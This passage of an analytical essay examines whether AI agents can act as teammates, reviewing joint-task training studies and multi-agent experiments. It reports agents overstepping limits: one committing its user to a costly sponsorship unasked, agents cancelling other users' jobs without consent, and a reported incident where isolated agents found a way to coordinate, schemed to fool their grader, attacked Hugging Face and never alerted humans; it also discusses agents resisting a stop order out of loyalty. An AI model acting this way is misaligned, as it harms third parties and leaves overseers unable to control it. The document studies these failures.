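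The ledger experiment shows that this last distinction can matter in practice. Llama-3.1-8B recorded 97% of valid releases but carried out 24% of the promises that Alice or her delegate had cancelled. Gemma recorded every valid release and carried out only 4% of the cancelled promises. So a written record can guide one model's behaviour and have little effect on another's. Leighton would presumably say that Gemma doesn't own its promises either, since it is only responding to more text. But then it isn't clear what a model could do to count as owning one. It is also hard to reconcile Leighton's claim that the argument concerns current kinds of model with the claim that better training can't close the gap.

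The objection may also exclude too much. According to *The Sense of Commitment*, strict accounts of commitment may wrongly exclude very young children. A three-year-old who hands back a toy before leaving a game probably couldn't pass Leighton's test. Still, adults can scold the child, and the child will mind the scolding. Parents also expect the child to grow into full responsibility, partly through being scolded.

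Some philosophers think a machine can take part in a joint action without being a full partner. *From tools to social agents* argues that joint actions can be asymmetric, with less demanding conditions for the artificial partner than for the human one. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby explain the asymmetry in terms of means and ends. An artificial system can be excellent at choosing means, perhaps good enough for people to leave that choice to it entirely, but it doesn't choose or reconsider the end, which comes from the designer or user. They propose treating such a partner as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) consider whether future language models might be "junior participants" in joint actions.

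This describes Alice and the assistant well, since she decides that there will be a meeting and the assistant works out how to get her a room. It answers the objection that a model must be either a full partner or a tool. It is less helpful with the objection that nobody can hold the model to account. Strasser and Wilby suggest that a system could have some moral responsibility within a limited domain, but they admit that it seems senseless to blame or forgive one. They raise the possibility of liability insurance, which would compensate Alice but still leave the assistant with nothing to lose.

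Another reply is that commitments don't depend on anyone's state of mind. Both Tang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues take their definitions from a computer science tradition that treats a commitment as a relation between parties, which they create by what they say and can track publicly. On this view, the assistant made a commitment when it wrote "Will do" in a channel where Alice could reasonably rely on it. Similarly, when a hotel's website confirms a booking, the guest has a claim to a room whether or not the website feels bound.

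I find this the most convincing of the replies, but the hotel example also shows its limits. The hotel owes the guest a room, and the website only made the promise on the hotel's behalf. If assistants are like that website, then the operator, not the assistant, owes Alice something, and the assistant's role would be to carry out the operator's commitment. It would still matter whether the assistant keeps track of whose promise it is, just as it matters whether a hotel's receptionist does.

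Leighton reaches a similar conclusion, that responsibility lies with the developers who train a model, the operators who deploy it and the users who decide to rely on it. Empty promises are a fairly clear case. The operator chose not to give the assistant a scheduler and didn't tell the assistant it lacked one, so the missed reminder is largely the operator's fault.

Responsibility is harder to assign in other cases. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* describes a widening "responsibility gap", where it is hard to hold either an artificial system or the company behind it responsible. Alice's missing room could easily fall into this gap. The developer trained the assistant to be obliging, the operator wrote no policy on who may cancel, and Bob, to whom Alice would probably complain first, cancelled a booking that wasn't his.

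## Does training models on joint tasks make them better partners?

The argument that models never take part in joint activity applies only to pretraining. Post-training often gives the model something like a partner. How closely this resembles joint activity depends on who the partner is, what is rewarded, and what the partner can do when the model fails to do its share.

| Kind of training | Partner | What earns the reward | Can the partner object or leave? |
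|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single replies | Someone who marks the reply | How good that reply looks | Can give a low mark, but has no share of the task to abandon |
| Conversations with a simulated user | A model playing a user | How the conversation turns out | Can correct the model, and keeps pursuing its own goal |
| Teams of models | Copies or other models | The team's score or the model's own | Can disagree, and sometimes refuse a deal |
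| Assistance games | A program that imitates a person | A reward both share but only the person knows | Can undo the model's work, but gains nothing by leaving |

Training a model on ratings of single replies gives it the least practice with a partner. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that such ratings also discourage the model from asking what the user wants, because they reward the immediate response. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add in *AssistanceZero* that raters sometimes approve replies that only look helpful, which rewards deception.

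### Scoring a reply by what comes after it

CollabLLM is a training method that scores a reply by its likely effect on the rest of the conversation. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user who has a goal in mind, such as a particular article. The method works like this:

1. The model writes a reply.
2. The simulated user responds, the model replies again, and they continue for a few turns. Repeating this gives several possible continuations.
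3. Each resulting conversation gets a score.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the reply in step 1, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

In symbols, the reward for reply $m_j$ at turn $j$ is

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^{*}(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\big]$$

where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $f$ is a possible continuation, and $g$ is the user's goal. The score for a whole conversation $t$ has three parts:

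$$R^{*}(t \mid g) \approx S(\text{final answer}, y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

$S$ compares the final answer with a reference solution $y_g$. The middle term penalizes length, and $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how interactive the conversation was.

In one example, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately wrote code that also put everything in lower case and removed common words, without asking whether the user wanted this. The user objected, but the final code was still wrong. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its final code passed every test.

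A judge that saw only the first replies preferred the one that gave code immediately to the one that asked a question. When the replies were scored on correct code, both got zero, because the first was wrong and the second delayed answering. The question scored much higher only when the score included the next two or three turns.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, in several versions. This is how one of them did with simulated users:

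| | Similarity to the target article (0–100) | Working code | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Untrained model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The improvements are real but small in absolute terms. Interactivity improved much more, with the trained model scoring 92 out of 100 on the article task and the prompted model 62, but the training reward included a rating of interactivity.

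In a study where 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, CollabLLM also raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. One person complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given it, so the training hadn't fully taught it to keep track of common ground.

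Wu and colleagues also tested whether the habit of asking carried over to a new task. They gave a version trained only on code a set of questions about passages of text, some of them ambiguous. The untrained model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions and about 10% of the clear ones. After training, the figures were 53% and 28%. So the model had learned to ask more often in general, but more so when the question was ambiguous.

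### Helping with a goal only the other player knows

An assistance game treats the person as a player in the same game as the machine. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot always receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Together they try to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\big], \qquad r_t = R(s_t, h_t, b_t; \theta)$$

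The reward $r_t$ at step $t$ depends on the situation $s_t$, the human's action $h_t$, the robot's action $b_t$, and what the human wants, $\theta$. $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible $\theta$ and has to learn more about $\theta$ from what the human does.

Suppose Ana wants a table either by the window or against the wall, and a robot is going to carry it. They both get 10 points if the table ends up where she wants it and nothing if it doesn't. Asking her costs them both 1 point, because it takes up her time. If the robot gives the window a probability of $p$, then

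$$\text{value of guessing} = 10p, \qquad \text{value of asking} = 10 - 1 = 9$$

At $p = 0.7$, guessing is worth 7 points, so the robot should ask. Above 0.9, it should carry the table without asking. If Ana has already swept the floor by the window, the robot might reasonably raise its probability to 0.95, and then a question would waste her time. This also gives Ana a reason to sweep there first, where the robot can see her. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the human player acted in ways that taught the robot, and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching.

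Real goals are much harder to infer than where a table should go. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in Minecraft, a block-building game. The human player has a plan of a house that the assistant can't see. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and its reward also depended on what the human did, so it learned to leave the blocks alone. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. Its network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and it uses these predictions to plan ahead.

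Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a program that imitates human players, based on recordings of five people. They compared it with an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert human helper. With the simulated human, the results were:

| | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Assistant that imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
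| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7 and a human expert's 4.0. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. The imitator learned from only about nine recorded sessions with an expert, though, so it might have done better with more.

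The shared reward is important to the design. While trying to get PPO to work, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because an assistant might stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. In the office experiment, o3 withheld information from its colleagues, possibly for a similar reason.

But an assistance game leaves out much of what people do when they share a goal. The players don't have to agree to anything, because the rules give them both the same reward from the start. Neither can gain by abandoning the other, so the assistant gets no practice with a partner who is tempted to leave. An assistant may not even need to share a person's goal to be useful. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that fills in the predictable text and leaves the important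 decisions to the programmer, without trying to infer what the programmer wants.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch an assistance game for language models. A model would chat with a simulated user who has a task in mind, and a separate judge that is told the task would decide whether the conversation had accomplished it. Because the judge is separate, a model that fooled the user into thinking the task was done would still get a low reward. CollabLLM is already close to this setup.

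### Training models with each other

Several models can also learn together. In *MAPoRL* (2025), they answer the same question over several rounds and can read each other's earlier answers. The reward for each answer depends on its own quality and the quality of all the models' later answers, so a model gets more reward for writing something that helps the others.

After this training, a model working alone did about as well at school maths as before (61.1% correct, up from 60.9%). Only groups improved, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of task. Groups trained to judge whether one statement follows from another improved from 67.7% to 72.0% over three rounds of maths, while untrained groups fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. All the models in a trained group had the same training, so these results don't show whether they would also work better with new partners.

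Training on transcripts of successful discussions lowered the models' third-round accuracy to about 11 points below that of untrained models. Together with the Minecraft imitator, this suggests that models can learn something from practice with partners that they don't learn from recordings of partners. But it is weak support for the argument from missing participation, because *MAPoRL* used only 1,280 transcripts and acknowledges that many more might have worked.

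Other team training has produced larger gains. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports that training raised accuracy on planning puzzles from 14–47% to at least 96%, with smaller gains in code and maths. It also made the agents more specialised in their roles, which helps a fixed team but might make an agent less useful to an unfamiliar partner. In *CoRe-Code* (2026), training a planner and a programmer together worked better than training only one of them.

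Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trains a main agent to divide a job among sub-agents. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), this training changes only the main agent and ignores the sub-agents' intermediate steps. A later version can direct up to 300 sub-agents, an arrangement that Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares to an organisation with a boss and employees. The training should make the main agent better at delegating, but its sub-agents never object to an assignment as a colleague might.

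Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found that Kimi is the clearest public case of a company training models to coordinate. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how agents work in parallel in their coding products, but have not said whether they train the models to coordinate.

Some training uses partners who want different things. In Sotopia, a simulated social world, two agents talk while each pursues a private goal. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate how much each remark in finished conversations contributed to the speaker's goal, the relationship and learning something new. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on these ratings. On the hardest scenarios, it scored 7.17 out of 10 for reaching its goal, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. The gains persisted across five partner models and five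 judges.

Human judges saw less improvement than GPT-4o did. When Yu and colleagues added the relationship and learning ratings to the goal rating, GPT-4o's score for the trained model rose from 7.21 to 7.81, while the human score rose from 5.80 to 5.89. The relationship counted in training because it helped the model reach its own goal. A con artist builds relationships for the same reason, so better scores in Sotopia aren't evidence that a model has come to share its partner's goals.

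*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gave the partner more power. The model discusses a dilemma with a frozen copy of itself that has an opposing outlook. For instance, one side may want to minimise costs and the other to maximise quality. If they don't agree on a concrete plan within seven turns, the reward is zero. If they do, a judge scores how well the plan serves both sides' ability to act and a few related values. The trained model got substantially better at resolving conflicts and kept its general abilities. But giving no reward when the two sides fail to agree could also teach a model to give in, which GPT-4o already did too readily in the tangram puzzles.

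### New tasks and new partners

Success with a training partner may not carry over to other partners. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning did well on harder tasks in a familiar environment but transferred less well to unfamiliar environments.

The variety of training partners seems to matter a lot. In a cooking task in *NestRL* (2026), two existing methods succeeded 53% and 35% of the time with partners who adapted to them. Training the same methods with adaptive partners raised their success rates to 87% and 92%. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trained game-playing agents with some partners that stuck to one convention and others that could switch between several. The agents learned to find out what a partner could do and to steer it towards the best plan available to both.

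Neither result is about training language models, but *NestRL* also tested a language-model agent that had never practised with these partners. It succeeded 89% of the time when every partner could cook every recipe, because it could take the lead. When partners differed in what they could do, its success rate fell to 33%.

Models can get better at working with unfamiliar partners without joint training. The cooking programs that Chirra and colleagues tested improved as the models that wrote them became more capable in general. A study of joint training therefore needs to compare the jointly trained model with one that got the same amount of practice alone. But leading models still struggle in very simple games when they play directly with independently developed partners, as Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*.

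### Would a trained model say it was leaving?

Higher scores on joint tasks can't show that a model grasps what a shared goal involves, because the model could raise its scores by learning whatever the reward measures. A better test is whether the model also shows cooperative behavior that training didn't reward. For example, if a model trained to fit its plans to a partner's also starts giving notice before it leaves, it may have learned something more general about what partners owe each other.

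Researchers could train a model on shared programming jobs and reward it only when the merged program works. They would remove training conversations in which an agent announces that it is stopping, and choose jobs where such an announcement wouldn't affect the result. Then they would give the model a different kind of job with an unfamiliar partner, and have its operator call it away halfway through. They would check whether the model tells its partner it is leaving, even though doing so would use up a step it needs for its next task.

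If training on joint tasks makes a model a better partner, it should notify its partner more often, mainly when the partner is relying on it and especially when the two have agreed to work together. The increase should also be larger than in a model that practised the same jobs alone. A general increase wouldn't be enough, since the model may just have become more talkative, as CollabLLM did when it asked more questions about clear passages as well as ambiguous ones.

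Even then, the training might only have brought out what the model had learned from stories about people who apologise before they leave. That would still be worth knowing, because it would suggest that models can learn the idea from text and the habit of acting on it from joint practice. A negative result would be harder to interpret. If training never penalises leaving silently, the model could lose a courtesy it already had, so researchers would also need to test it before training.

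Giving notice before leaving a joint task is a convenient behavior to test for, because published training methods have barely addressed leaving. None of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, which runs to May 2026, explicitly trains models to decide when a team should stop. The test needs a model with a public training record, because outsiders can't tell whether a commercial model trained in secret was rewarded for giving notice.

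## What does this mean for aligning AI teammates?

Many companies already describe AI agents as colleagues. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 76% of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. If an agent is only partly like a colleague, people can misjudge what it will do, and a team of agents can leave important work undone. An agent that is very like a colleague may instead be loyal to the wrong group or reluctant to stop.

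### When "I'll do it" sounds like a shared plan

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

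In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses Bratman's conditions to identify where user and agent diverged in cases like this one. Yao doesn't think they really share an intention. But the agent responds to feedback and breaks the user's goal into steps, which creates a "functional illusion" of shared activity that may lead users to supervise it less. Heyneman and the agent were both working towards Davos, but their subplans didn't mesh because the agent never asked him about the sponsorship.

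Yao wants courts to read the agent's log and classify the harmful step, not the whole incident. They would ask whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of steps led from that goal to the harm, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent asked before doing something risky. Who is liable then depends on what the log shows:

- **The agent chose a bad means to the user's goal.** This is the Davos case, and Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. The developer, or the business that deployed the agent, may be liable for letting it make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for approval. A user who knowingly gave it blanket authority to spend would share the blame.
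- **A person followed the agent's advice.** Lawyers in a 2023 New York case filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Professionals have a duty to check such advice, but the developer may be liable if the product presented guesses as established facts.
- **The agent pursued a goal nobody gave it.** Yao's example is a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. Here the developer would be liable for a defective product.

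One weakness of the contractor comparison is that an injured party can sue a human contractor but not an agent, so someone else has to be liable. Yao chooses the developer or deployer, which may be good policy but doesn't follow from the comparison. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions or how people rely on agents.

People may also rely on AI while knowing its limits. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, citing invented facts and weak maths, but used it anyway because it was always available and nobody would see their mistakes. Such students don't need to be told that the assistant isn't a partner.

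An experiment with more than 1,200 managers provides better evidence that social language matters. The managers reviewed documents containing planted errors, and the researchers told them that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was described as an "employee". They also assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI.

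The effect in these headline figures was largely limited to managers whose organisations had already put AI agents on the organisation chart, about 23% of the total. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy adds that managers checked most carefully when they thought a *human* had done the work, so they weren't simply treating the AI employee as they would a person. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, quotes the researchers as saying that AI employees are delegated work but "not monitored like human subordinates".

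The experiment suggests that a label can lead people to blame something that can't be held responsible. One manager's organisation had an agent called Kevin, and when something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) describes a similar problem with companion chatbots as "normative hollowing", where the conversation invites commitment but no participant has the obligations that would normally follow. The experiment changed the label on a finished document, so it doesn't show how "let's fix this together" affects someone during a conversation.

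### When every agent keeps to its own part

Responsibility can also become unclear among the agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

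In these experiments, either one agent did the whole job or a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model. Programs built by Claude Mythos Preview's teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those built by its single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, is evidently a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

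Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents' programs caught 24.1 points more cases than teams' programs. Once the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points:

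$$\text{share explained} = \frac{0.241 - 0.039}{0.241} \approx 84\%$$

This figure may be too high. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have led it to find more neglect in the runs that ended badly, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

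The evidence for the remedies is more convincing because the researchers changed the team directly. They had the project manager name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to edit any file. This raised the share of caught cases by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. Making *every* programmer responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did adding a group chat or having the agents review each other's work.

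However, an agent that keeps to its assigned part may be doing what its user wants. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that agents can also cause harm by taking initiative outside their assignment. The safety score also rewards even excessive caution, since a program that treated everybody would catch every case. So the teams' programs weren't necessarily worse overall, but they left more patients untreated to stay within budget than the same model would have alone. Naming a lead partly addresses the worry about initiative, because the lead has permission to act. All the models were Claude models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

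Agents that serve different people have even less reason to look after the whole. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The agents could message each other but had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar. These are the results for two models in three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

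| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed a group order or booking in which one user had asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

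Many agents in the larger teams did nothing at all. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Other agents did too much. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. (Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group result doesn't mean that the agents were good partners.)

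The group orders went wrong partly because the agents lacked common ground. The user's request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view only 47 to 67% of the time when it ordered. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, 46% succeeded without any change to the setup. Letting only a lead place the order made no real difference, at 47%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

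Each agent had only its own user's goal, so none of this shows that the agents failed to take up a group's goal. People may also have good reasons to want their own agent, which can keep their secrets and argue for them, even if a coordinator would get more done in total.

### When the group's goal is a bad one

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and some were given impossible tasks by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to message each other and used it to look for ways to fool the program they thought would grade them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly hoping to learn how the grading worked.

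Nobody designed this as a test of cooperation, but the agents' messages and private reasoning include examples of all six marks of joint activity:

1. *Tracking what the partner knows.* An agent with little time left sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task, which saw that it could skip a check the first agent had already made.
2. *Fitting plans together.* Agents gave jobs to named owners and posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop others interfering. This didn't always work. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to object.
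3. *Helping the partner.* Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances.
4. *Trying to bring back a partner who stops.* One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. Another pressed it to go ahead.
5. *Giving notice.* An agent that found that its stolen access no longer worked decided to tell the others, though it had no further use for the access itself. This is close to the duty that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes wrote into their definition of joint commitment.
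6. *Holding the partner to account.* The message to the reluctant agent included the words "please honor commit". The agent wavered, reasoned that fairness favoured going ahead, and apparently decided to do so.

The examples of the fourth and sixth marks are particularly interesting because the experiments on models provide almost no evidence about either. But an agent that only wanted to pass its own test could have done much of this too, since a way to fool the grader would have helped every agent, itself included. Many of the agents that took risks also believed they had already been disqualified, and one reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero".

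Self-interest is a worse explanation for why some agents left behind scripts to report on the grading after their runs had ended. These agents couldn't benefit from the reports, and at least one called leaving a script altruistic. Their behavior resembles that of the three-and-a-half-year-olds who kept working after getting their own reward. But the agent that first suggested these scripts deleted its own just before finishing, because the script might have hurt its score.

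The agents' motives were mixed at best. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 21 in helping their peers or the group. An OpenAI researcher also said the agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances. These agents may not be typical, because most of the activity came from one internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

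This was joint activity on an undemanding account like Butterfill's. It is much less clear whether the agents owed each other anything in Gilbert's sense, but that made no difference to the people at Hugging Face. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have reached alone. Over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and one gave "peers doing it" among its reasons to continue. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

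Cooperation also restrained the group once. An agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to ask for some data. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. This was a good decision, but it depended on one agent happening to object, and no similar objection stopped the attack.

### Loyal to a partner, or open to correction?

An agent that honors its commitments to its partners may be harder to stop. This nearly follows from Gilbert's account, in which neither party can end a joint commitment alone. If a user and an assistant really had such a commitment, the user would need the assistant's agreement to call off the job, and few users would accept that.

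On Gilbert's account, people can also agree from the start that one of them may leave at will, as Patty and Fred did on Fifth Avenue. An assistant could therefore work on terms that let the user end the job at any time. It could still ask why or point out what would be left unfinished, but then it would have to stop.

The terms also have to cover people outside the partnership. Suppose an assistant has promised Ana a report by midnight, but the company that runs the assistant orders it to stop because it is leaking customers' data. A good partner would tell Ana that it is stopping, so that she can make other plans. If it carried on because Ana was relying on it, it would be loyal to her but would disobey the company and keep leaking customers' data.

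There is little direct evidence that models behave this way. The agent that gave in to "please honor commit" shows that appealing to a promise can change what an agent does, but METR doesn't describe any human ordering it to stop. The small models that booked a room after Alice had cancelled seem to have done so because they forgot the cancellation, not out of loyalty.

The case for building AI as a teammate is that people can't foresee everything an agent should do. Someone has to notice that the finished sepsis program misses patients, even if nobody assigned that job. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an agent that suggested clearer error messages for new users without being asked, and more new users completed the set-up the following week. A person directing hundreds of agents step by step would also lose most of the benefit of having them.

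The case for building AI as a tool under direction is that a person remains responsible, has reason to check the work, and can stop the tool without negotiating. The managers' experiment gives this some support. Heyneman would also have been better off with a tool that could only draft messages for him to approve. And a tool with no loyalty to other agents is less likely to join them in something its user never asked for.

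Developers can adopt some of the six marks without the others. An agent that tracks what its user knows, fits its plans to the user's, helps, and gives notice is easier to direct. The other two marks need limits when the partner is a person with the authority to stop the work. Reminding a user about an abandoned job is helpful, but continuing after a clear "stop" isn't. In assistance games, an agent has a reason to accept such a correction because it is evidence of what the person wants.

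This compromise may be hard to train. A model that learns to keep its word to people may become just as loyal to other agents, including ones that are misbehaving. But if it learns to stay strictly within its instructions, it may ignore the next problem like the sepsis one. None of these studies tests whether one model can learn to avoid both mistakes.

### Which practices have support?

The best-supported fix is to make one agent responsible for the overall result and give it the authority to act. This worked in the sepsis task, especially when combined with a written specification, and adding a lead improved the Claude teams that shared a computing budget. It doesn't address every kind of failure, though, because the problem in the group orders was unread messages.

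Good evidence supports making an agent read its messages before it does something final, though only in that one setting. Requiring a person's approval before risky steps is a sensible extension, and Yao would make it part of the legal standard of care. But Yao concedes that users may get used to approving everything.

The evidence for shared records of goals and plans is more mixed. Pairs of programming agents did much better with a shared scratchpad. Commitment ledgers helped small models remember cancellations, but also preserved their mistakes about who was entitled to cancel. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that records are necessary but not sufficient, because a plan can stay in a file long after the team has changed its mind. They cite a study in which giving agents files of background information raised costs without generally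 improving their success. They recommend building in ways for people and agents to question and update what a record means as the work changes. This advice draws on three case studies, and they haven't yet tested it.

Anthropic recommends writing decisions down where agents can find them, defining each member's role, letting humans set the overall goals, and giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. These recommendations fit the experimental results fairly well, but they come from a company's account of its own experience with a product it sells, without a comparison group.

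Calling an agent a tool and naming the person who answers for its work takes almost no effort, which is a good reason to do it even though the evidence comes from one experiment, and mainly from a minority of the managers in it. Giving agents a way to report problems to a human would also take little effort. Some agents in the July incident reasoned that they had no way to report what they had seen, but they didn't look for one, so a reporting channel might not help much unless developers also train agents to use it.
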